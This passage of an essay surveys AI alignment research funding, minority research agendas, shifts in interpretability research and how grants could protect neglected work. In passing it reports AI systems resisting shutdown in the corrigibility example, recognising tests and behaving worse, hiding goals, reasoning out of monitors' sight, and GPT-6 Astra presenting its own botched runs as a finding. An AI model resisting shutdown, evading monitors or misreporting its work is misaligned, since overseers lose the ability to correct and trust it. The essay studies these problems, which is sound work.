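| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
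| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million |

Coefficient's figures cover other catastrophic risks too. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2025. Replacing the $409 million with that amount lowers the bulletin's total for the year to about $508 million and puts Coefficient's share at about 70 percent, close to Fleck's estimate of 75 percent for ARPA's share of American AI funding. If the forecasts are right, Coefficient's share will fall to little more than half in 2026.

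The field has fewer independent donors than funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Research groups often draw on the same few sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the backers of one safety nonprofit.

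In 2024 Coefficient recorded $28 million in grants for technical safety research, of which 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for everything else, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). These figures exclude the companies' own spending on alignment. That spending pays for secure jobs, and the companies' staff also have permission to inspect and alter the internals of the newest models, which no grant can buy. Outside researchers can usually do that only with models whose developers have published the weights, and the best of those are some months behind. People also move between the main funder and the companies. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving after almost seven years to help design Claude's character.

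A good number of alignment researchers are dissatisfied with this mainstream. In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about a hundred researchers in the field, and most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AI matched human abilities. AE Studio promotes neglected approaches and the respondents were volunteers, so the survey is weak evidence of how many researchers are dissatisfied.

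### Two mathematical programs

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, bets that different minds arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to predict its effects. If concepts like "tree" and "person" summarize details in the same way, an AI system will learn them too. Engineers could then find these natural abstractions inside the system and use them to state what they want.

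Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell turned part of this idea into a theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a summary of what they have in common. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- To someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Someone can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are two long runs of tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias very nearly qualifies. Either run reveals the bias, and a person who knows the bias learns nothing about one run by looking at the other.

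Suppose a second mind makes the same predictions but uses a different summary, Λ′, which also accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Given Λ′, anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But Λ can be computed from either one, always with the same result, so Λ is independent of itself given Λ′. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Λ′ must determine Λ. The second mind therefore has all the information in the first mind's concept, whether or not it has a name for that concept.

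Versions of the proof allow for small errors, but it applies only to concepts that meet the conditions. Nobody has shown that the concepts alignment most needs, such as what a user would approve of after careful thought, meet those conditions. A network could also hold the information in a form that no engineer can find.

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Textbook statistics assumes that changing any of a model's weights changes what the model does. Neural networks break this rule. If the connection out of a hidden unit has strength 0, for example, the connections into it make no difference. The theory measures this slack with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. When d weights all matter, λ is d/2, and it is smaller when some of them are redundant. With n training examples, an idealized learner prefers the solution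 with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the average error.

Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a more complicated one has an error of 0.08 and a λ of 60. With 1,000 examples the simple solution scores about 169 and the complicated one about 494, so the learner picks the simple one. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 10,115 and 8,691, and the learner picks the complicated one. It switches at around 25,000 examples.

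A switch like this could matter for safety because a model might change how it reaches its answers without obviously changing its behavior. Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in 2023 to apply the theory to alignment, estimated λ repeatedly while training a language model with about three million weights. The estimates divided training into stages, and in one of them the model developed the parts it uses to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

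Most criticism of the program concerns the differences between this model and a commercial one. The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas companies train their models by gradient descent. Estimating λ also gets harder as networks grow. Still, this heterodox agenda has the clearest route into the mainstream, since it involves measuring real networks. The Arb Research review classifies it as interpretability.

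### Different machines and a different way to train

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, thinks that most alignment researchers are studying the wrong kind of AI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) holds that human intelligence comes mainly from one fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. Since 2019 he has worked on the risk that someone will discover the algorithm and build a machine that learns as people do but lacks their social instincts. In his account, older parts of the brain supply those instincts by rewarding some thoughts and punishing others. He reads neuroscience to find out how they do this, so that engineers could build something similar.

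Byrnes's main results so far are detailed hypotheses about how circuits in the brain could make a person care what others feel. Nobody can yet test them in the kind of machine he has in mind, because it does not exist. Hawkins started from a similar view of the cortex and tried for two decades to build a rival to deep learning from it, without success, which is some evidence against Byrnes's view. But if Byrnes is right, there may be very little time to do this work after the algorithm is discovered. The Astera Institute, a private research foundation, gave him a fellowship in 2022, and he publishes freely on the field's main forums.

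Bengio wants to avoid building agents in the first place. His proposed Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain its data and report how probable a statement is, and people could use it to check what a less trustworthy AI system was about to do. The calculation is an average over theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

Suppose a theory with probability 0.9 puts the risk of harm from some action at 0.1 percent, and a rival theory with probability 0.1 puts it at 30 percent. The average is about 3.1 percent, so a guard that blocks anything over 1 percent would stop the action. In 2024 Bengio and his colleagues proved that a more cautious guard, which relies on the most pessimistic theory that remains plausible, can limit the risk even when nobody knows which theory is true. But it may block much harmless activity,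 and a computer can't list every theory about the real world.

Critics also doubt that a good predictor would stay harmless. Anyone could ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal and then take that action, which turns the predictor back into an agent. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop such a predictor, starting with about $30 million. He is a dissenter only in his approach, since he has a Turing Award and governments ask for his advice.

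AE Studio's best-known project, self-other overlap, is much closer to ordinary machine learning. It starts from the thought that to deceive someone, a model has to represent itself differently from the person it deceives. Its researchers gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or about somebody else, and trained them to reduce

‖a(self) − a(other)‖²,

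the squared distance between the patterns of internal activity that the two sentences produced. They then tested the models with a story in which a burglar asks which of two rooms contains the more valuable object. A small model, Mistral 7B, sent him to the wrong room 73.6 percent of the time before the training and 17.2 percent afterward. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figure fell from 100 percent to 9.3 percent.

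The method is cheap and its effects are large. But it isn't clear that a safe AI system should tell a burglar where the valuables are, and the experiment provides little evidence about a model that deceives its developers for its own reasons. A model also needs to distinguish itself from others for many honest purposes, such as recognizing that a user hasn't seen a file the model has just read. AE Studio funds much of this work from its software business. It used models with public weights, so it didn't need any company's permission, but it would need a company's help to try the method on the strongest models.

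### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the alignment group most likely to resemble the suppressed minority of the popular story. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build superhuman AI. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. At the time, almost nobody outside MIRI was studying this problem full-time.

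By 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had settled on agent foundations, a program to work out the mathematics of agents that reason about themselves and the world they are part of. Its researchers thought nobody could build a safe agent of this kind without understanding such agents in theory.

"Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, is an example of this style of work. Suppose a machine values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is an even chance that someone will press its off switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth 5 on average, and disabling it is worth 10. The designers could make shutdown worth 10 too, so that the machine gains nothing by resisting. But then it has no reason to protect the switch, or to put one in any new machine it builds. If they make shutdown worth 11, it will try to get itself switched off.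 Soares and his colleagues found no set of values that met all their requirements, and the problem is still open.

MIRI's best result, logical induction (2016), concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine does. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues imagined a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, the price of "the trillionth digit of this number is 7" should settle near 10 cents if nobody can yet compute the digit or see a pattern. Garrabrant and his colleagues offered the algorithm, which is far too slow to use, as theory.

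Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016 with the help of outside reviewers. It concluded that the research had made limited progress and was less likely to reduce the risks from AI than other work it could support, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017, after a leading machine learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction, Open Philanthropy promised $3.75 million over three years. Its grants to MIRI totaled more than $14 million by 2020. Adjusted for inflation, its annual funding was several times what ONR could offer Rosenblatt. Two donors gave MIRI about $20 million more in cryptocurrency in 2021.

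In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research and decided to keep most of the results secret in case they helped people build dangerous systems. In 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed. Its leaders came to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built superhuman AI, and in January 2024 they made policy and public communication MIRI's priorities. The agent foundations team left that year.

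Some of those researchers did lose their posts, but the program's own founders ended it. They understood it better than anyone and had the money to continue, so this was not suppression, just as Widrow's move to adaptive filters was not. The secrecy makes MIRI's record harder to judge, because outsiders have only MIRI's own verdict on how promising the unpublished work was.

MIRI has since become more influential. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that the book was an instant bestseller, that Bengio praised it, and that a member of Congress held it up in the chamber. They are describing their own success, but sales and endorsements are easy to check. These are achievements in persuasion and do not bring the mathematical problems closer to a solution.

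### Looking for suppression

MIRI's leaders also help decide who else gets funding, whereas no perceptron researcher had a comparable role at ARPA. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, among the evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. That round distributed $34 million, 86 percent of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Yudkowsky and Soares are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons.

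Other heterodox work has its own sources of support. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. At Carnegie Mellon, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer directs a laboratory for conceptual safety research. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer lists questions that came up at a December 2025 alignment workshop, including whether "agents" are a good way to think about AI at all. That such doubts were raised there is evidence that the field has not closed its venues to them.

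Some funding has also been lost. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, many of them to individuals without institutional backing. Manifund reports that the fund's giving fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, and that the fund announced its closure in August 2026. Its managers blamed this partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals. *Closing the LTFF* says that three quarters of the remaining money will go to the kinds of projects the fund used to support. Newer programs provide more money in total than was lost, but they often pay people to enter the field, which does little for someone who has spent five years on an unpopular theory.

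Small funds for theoretical work turn away most applicants. In its first round, the Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Its manager wants more research on corrigibility, so the rejections reflect the fund's small size rather than hostility to the subject.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to admitting that some good research goes unfunded for reasons unrelated to its quality. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support" certain areas and organizations, and estimates that other donors can therefore find opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. *An update from Good Ventures* also explains its 2024 decision to leave several smaller causes, which together made up under 5 percent of its annual giving. Donors may choose what to be associated with,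 but when one donor provides most of a field's money, its reasons for staying out of an area become an obstacle for everyone who works there. There is no public record of which alignment agendas lost money this way, or how much.

One researcher, Wentworth, did publicly lose a grant. SFF recommended it in September 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on October 3, after learning of public statements by him that SFF called objectionable and contrary to its values. It had already paid him a smaller, earlier grant. The withdrawal might count as suppression under a strict reading of the definition, because the evidence about natural abstractions had not changed. But SFF's evaluators had just endorsed the research, and its stated objection was to his public statements. The case shows that a program is vulnerable when it depends on one person, more than it shows prejudice against his ideas.

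None of this amounts to much suppression. The marginal agendas are small compared with evaluations or interpretability, but most have had years of funding, places to publish and respectful critics. Their main problem is a shortage of researchers. The well-paid alignment jobs are at companies and involve working on those companies' models, which draws people away from theory even if no one disapproves of it.

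### How interpretability changed course

A mainstream agenda can lose favor too. For years the most ambitious branch of interpretability tried to reverse-engineer networks completely and describe how their parts produce their behavior. Individual neurons looked like the natural parts to study, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept across several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts.

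To untangle them, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It describes a pattern of activity x as a sum of features, each with a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, and training reduces

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + c Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term makes the description accurate. The second makes most of the strengths zero, so only a few features are active at once and a person might be able to name them. The method became the most popular in the field, and the Arb Research review lists 44 outputs under it for 2025.

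The autoencoder proved less useful than people had hoped. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's team compared ways to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, and detectors built on the autoencoder's features did worse than a linear probe. A linear probe is a single weighted sum trained on labeled examples, much like one of Rosenblatt's response units. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favor of problems where it could measure its progress.

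Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that began with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behavior in tests might not have carried over to real use. When Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model behaved somewhat worse. They had learned something important without explaining how the rest of the network worked.

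Anthropic's interpretability team, long the leading advocate of fully explaining how models work, announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team's priorities had moved over the past year toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text were working. Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a main defense.

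Part of the reason was urgency. Safety teams have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Incidents in which models misbehaved had also created demand for investigators who could establish what a model was "thinking" at the time.

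Two months earlier, Nick Cammarata had argued that researchers were losing faith in full explanation just as it was becoming possible. He helped discover the cat-and-car neuron at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he says that he and his colleagues misread the early evidence for superposition. In his account, a neuron usually has one main job and grows related offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which looks like a separate job to anyone who has not watched it develop. He did a preliminary audit of an open model with 32 billion weights, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimated that about 90 percent of the cases he examined had one main job, another 7 percent had two related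 jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

Other researchers were not persuaded. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. Hilton and Cammarata may be measuring different things, since someone could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how billions of connections combine to produce an answer.

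People may also see order where there isn't any. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which the usual statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A good test of Cammarata's percentages would be to have raters label neurons without knowing whether they came from a trained network or a random one.

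The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic changed direction voluntarily, because of their own results and the problems they faced. Cammarata can keep testing his view without their approval, since he works at Goodfire and can examine open models with up to trillions of weights. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

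## Whether the lesson carries over to alignment, and how to act on it

Suppression has done little harm to alignment's marginal research agendas so far, but the argument from AI's history is also a warning that it could. The argument's fourth premise is that alignment research has the same social structure as early AI.

### What alignment shares with early AI

Alignment research gets most of its charitable money from one funder, much as early AI depended on ARPA. Now, as then, funders know the people they fund. Licklider, who started ARPA's support for AI, had worked with Minsky and McCarthy at a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and directed its work on AI, is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic himself. These ties are not improper, and trust speeds up grants, but they make it harder for outsiders with unusual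 ideas to be heard.

The available tools also favor some questions over others, much as LISP favored symbolic programs. A student can download free software for testing language models and have results within a week, but no comparable software exists for testing whether a theory of agents is correct.

Alignment is worse off than early AI in one respect. ARPA did not sell symbolic programs, but the companies that control the strongest models make money from those models. They have good reason to fund methods that make the models safer and more useful, but much less reason to fund work like Bengio's, which would replace agents with a different kind of system.

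The differences are also large. Symbolic AI dominated its field for about twenty years, while the favored approaches in alignment change much faster. The two best-known interpretability teams gave up their most ambitious goal within about a year of each other.

Many of alignment's funders come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for neglected ways of doing good, and they have paid for research they doubted, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI. In the 1960s, the equivalent would have been ARPA supporting Rosenblatt for years in case Minsky was wrong. But a funder can still change its mind, and when it provides most of the money, everyone who depends on it has to look for new support at the same time.

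The mainstream also has a weaker claim to its position than symbolic AI had, so the field has less reason to converge on one approach. By 1965 symbolic programs could do things that perceptrons could not. Today's alignment methods make models helpful and mostly well behaved, but nobody has shown that either these methods or the heterodox agendas will work on systems much more capable than people.

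So the fourth premise is about half right. Alignment funding is concentrated, as early AI's was, and the field depends on companies in a way that early AI did not, but its leaders have been much more willing to support their rivals.

### An unknown deadline

Forty-three years passed between *Perceptrons* and the ImageNet victory. Many alignment researchers think they have far less time and that a serious failure could be irreversible, but people draw opposite conclusions from this.

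On one reading, the field doesn't have time for slow programs. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that it has at least five years before it needs a working method, and a 15 percent chance that it has at least twenty. A theoretical program that needs twenty years and then has a 10 percent chance of success would have a 1.5 percent chance of helping. A modest method that needs five years and then has a 5 percent chance of success would have a 2.5 percent chance. The money should then go to whatever engineers can apply to the next few generations of models, and most of that work is mainstream.

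The other reading starts from the consequences of being wrong. AI researchers could try symbols first and return to networks later, so their mistake about layered networks delayed them by some years. If the first big failure of alignment is a catastrophe, nobody will be able to try the second approach afterward, so researchers have to develop it alongside the first.

These readings are compatible. A short deadline favors fast programs over slow ones, whether mainstream or heterodox, and because failure could be irreversible, it makes sense to support several of them. A funder who is unsure about the deadline also has reason to keep a few slow programs going, because they would be most useful if AI develops more slowly than expected or governments delay it. Some researchers instead expect failures to be gradual and fixable. If they are right, alignment is more like ordinary engineering, and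 the case for hedging is about as strong as in other fields.

### No ImageNet for alignment

In 2012, anyone could check Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's result by counting their network's mistakes, so they did not have to persuade their critics by argument. Alignment researchers may not get a result that is so easy to check in time, because their methods have to work in a situation that has not yet arisen, where a system is more capable than the people checking it and has a real opportunity to do great damage.

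Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures. A system with probability p of doing something disastrous in each task will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. A thousand clean tests are compatible with nearly three disasters in every thousand tasks, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests. Even those would be weak evidence if the system recognized the tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

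Some partial substitutes exist. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. This kind of exercise comes closest to ImageNet, because only the organizers know the answer and teams can enter with any theory. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

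Another kind of test imitates people supervising a system smarter than they are. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4. With their best method, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. This is encouraging, but the test measured how much of its ability GPT-4 showed, and a deceptive model might behave differently.

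Theorists who have no system to enter could publish predictions before each new generation of models. Wentworth's theory, for example, suggests that separately trained models will share certain concepts, so someone who has found such a concept in one model should be able to find it in another. If mainstream researchers expected the search to fail and it succeeded, the result would be the kind of novel fact that Lakatos wanted a research program to predict.

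Whoever runs these tests would need to keep them secret and replace them often, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Even then, the tests would be better at ruling out methods than vindicating them, because a method that passes may still fail when the stakes are real. An unpopular agenda therefore can't count on one contest to win over its critics, and may need support that doesn't depend on winning.

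### Reserved budgets and lotteries

A funder can set aside part of its budget for approaches that its usual advisers would not choose. This need not cost much, because several of the marginal agendas need little equipment. Fifty theorists at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 2 percent of what the largest funders gave in 2025. But if the usual advisers control this money, they will probably spend it on the most conventional proposals.

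CIFAR's program for Hinton's group is the best-known precedent, but it is a single success with no comparison group. The Pioneer award of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which reserves money for bold biomedical research, provides better evidence. In an evaluation of its first winners, reviewed by the science blog Nintil, outside experts rated the winners' papers well above those of similar scientists with ordinary grants. But a random selection of ordinary grants with the same total cost would have produced about twice as many publications. Some of the reserved money also paid for work that would have happened without it, since 80 percent of unsuccessful applicants pursued their idea at least partly anyway. Alignment theorists without university posts have fewer other means of support, but a funder should still ask them what they would do without the grant.

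Choosing proposals partly at random is another way to get around the advisers. Suppose four reviewers score a conventional proposal 7, 7, 7 and 7, and an unusual one 10, 10, 4 and 3. The averages are 7 and 6.75, so a panel that ranks by average score will prefer the first. If every proposal that averages at least 6 goes into a draw, the two have the same chance. A threshold of 7 would exclude the unusual one, so whoever sets the threshold still has a lot of power.

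*Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (Knoke) describes such a draw, which Germany's Volkswagen Foundation introduced in 2017 in a program for risky research. A jury picked its 15 to 20 favorites from a shortlist of 80 to 120 proposals. The foundation then drew the same number again by lottery from all the eligible proposals, including the favorites. The share of grants going to women rose from one in six to one in four, largely because early-career researchers did better under the draw. DORA (2025), which campaigns to change how institutions assess research, reports that the foundation also funded more minority subject areas, a finding more relevant here.

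About 60 percent of the projects led to publications, whether the jury or the draw had chosen them. On this measure, the jury's favorites were no better than the rest of the eligible proposals, although critics of the draw said that scientific quality should always decide. The measure is crude and would not show whether one group had produced a breakthrough.

The evidence from Britain is mostly about who applies for and wins grants. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. According to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60 percent of them passed the quality threshold. A larger share of awards went to Black and Asian researchers, while the share going to researchers outside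 Oxford, Cambridge and London rose only from 85 to 87 percent. The academy did not report whether the winners' ideas were more varied, and it extended the trial to 2028 partly because it could not yet judge the research.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award grants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers who had entered it. The winners published 5 percent fewer papers than the losers, but the plausible range for the grants' effect runs from a 33 percent reduction to a 39 percent increase. The study compares funded researchers with unfunded ones, so it can't show whether a lottery chooses better than a panel. But only a lottery makes such a fair comparison possible. If an alignment fund had drawn lots among its promising applicants for the past ten years, it would now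 have much better evidence of what its grants achieved.

The lottery can also come before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German funding program that drew lots and then sent the winners to reviewers. They estimated that this reduced the total cost of the process.

Lotteries would suit small exploratory grants in alignment, where a fund may be able to pay for eight of a hundred applicants. They are a bad way to support a team that has to stay together for ten years.

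### Long grants and agreed endings

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun could wait for better computers because they had permanent posts. Many independent alignment researchers depend on short grants and need something to show reviewers each time they apply.

The best-known evidence for longer support comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that HHMI support raised publications by 39 percent and publications among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The HHMI investigators also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than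 their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures if security encouraged people to take risks.

Nintil gives good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Before HHMI appointed them, the investigators had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent as the comparison group. HHMI also interviews candidates, so it may notice promise that doesn't show in publication counts. Another estimate in the same study, less easily distorted by earlier trends, puts the gain in top papers at 43 percent. And HHMI picks scientists who have already had a big success, while most heterodox alignment researchers have not had one.

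Long grants make it more important to know when to stop funding a project. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending most of them early. An example shows when this works. Suppose a funder has $10 million, each project costs $200,000 a year for five years, and one project in twenty is sound. The funder can pay for ten projects in full, or start more and review them after a year. In the second and third rows of the table, 20 percent of the unsound projects pass the review.

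| Policy | Projects started | Sound projects funded to the end, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0.5 |
| Review that 80% of sound projects pass | 26 | 1.0 |
| Review that 30% of sound projects pass | 27 | 0.4 |

Early reviews double the number of sound projects if promise shows quickly, and do harm if it doesn't. Neural networks in 1970 would have been in the third row. Nintil also points out that researchers respond to the rules. If they know a review is coming after a year, they may never propose work that takes five years.

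One compromise is for the funder and the researchers to agree at the start on what the program should achieve and by when. The goals should be steps in the program's own plan, because a young program will usually lose a direct comparison with the leading approach. A team working on natural abstractions might commit to finding the same concept in two separately trained models within three years, using a method it describes in advance. If it failed, the funder could reduce its support over two years, as HHMI does, and the team could publish what it tried. Another group could then resume the work if the obstacle disappeared.

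### Getting opponents to agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say in advance what each result would mean. Block and Minsky could have used one to test their opposing intuitions about layered networks.

Collaboration between opponents has limits when the question is broad. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss the risk for several weeks. Afterward, the typical worried participant still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the typical skeptic put it at about 0.1 percent. They found few questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups much closer together. Narrower disputes are more promising. Hilton and Cammarata, for example, could choose a small network and agree on what someone who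 understood it should be able to predict.

Outsiders also need access to the systems they have theories about. A customer's access was not enough in Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise, and most independent researchers have no more than that to the newest models. Companies reasonably worry that giving more people access would make the weights easier to steal. They could let visitors work under supervision on company computers, or a government institute could host the experiments. Computing time is easier to share, and Amazon's cloud business has offered some to researchers in Britain's Alignment Project.

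### Objections to protecting minority work

Money for unpopular agendas could instead fund some good alternatives. Researchers who test current models keep finding real misbehavior, and would probably find more with another grant. But if the forecasts hold, the largest funders will roughly triple their combined giving in 2026, and it will become harder to spend each extra million well in popular areas. Good researchers are scarcer than money. An unpopular program may do harm if it draws a strong engineer away from monitoring, but if it employs a mathematician who would otherwise have left the field, the mainstream loses only the money for the salary.

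Calling a program "heterodox" can also protect weak work from criticism. A researcher with poor results can blame the mainstream, and a funder who feels guilty about how Rosenblatt was treated may accept the excuse. Most rejected programs are unsound, so funders should not award grants because a program was rejected. If they did, a program might have to stay unpopular to keep its funding. It would be better to reserve the money for questions and methods that few people are working on, and to hold those people to the goals they agreed to.

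Some agendas could also help people build dangerous AI. If Byrnes worked out how the cortex learns, someone could use his account to build the machine he worries about, and a better theory of how networks learn could make them cheaper to train. The same objection applies to mainstream research. Training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into ChatGPT. Funders can ask about this risk before they make a grant and have a few trusted people read sensitive results before publication. Complete secrecy has a drawback, as MIRI found, because outsiders can't correct research they never see.

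These objections narrow the fifth premise but do not defeat it. They support small, time-limited protection for promising neglected work, but not a general rule that the field should protect whatever its leaders dislike.

### What automated research changes

A dissenter used to need a laboratory, or at least some students, to test an idea. AI agents can now do part of that work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since records began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too. Its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, twice the share in March.

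The evaluation group METR measured the benefit in a small randomized trial (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. Making a program faster is an unusually clear goal, so the benefit may be smaller for work on a vague new theory.

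Minority programs should gain the most from trials that take less work, because they have the fewest people. Theoretical agendas may do especially well, since AI systems can now prove hard theorems and proof checkers can confirm the results. Research that would have taken twenty years might then be finished by a much earlier deadline.

But the companies still have the advantage. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and at that rate an outsider's $100,000 grant would last about six weeks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear, so researchers may still have to persuade whoever owns the computers.

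Agents also do little to make research more varied. At OpenAI, people still decide what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what agents produce. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reported an earlier round, found that models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If thousands of researchers ask the same few models what to try next, they may get similar advice and all neglect the same possibilities.

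Badly run trials could do more harm than unoriginal suggestions. In one of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An agent could make the same mistake when testing an unpopular idea and report that the idea does not work. Few people would check, because most would have expected the idea to fail. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing the full setup of each failed trial and having a different model, or a person who believes in the idea, run it again.
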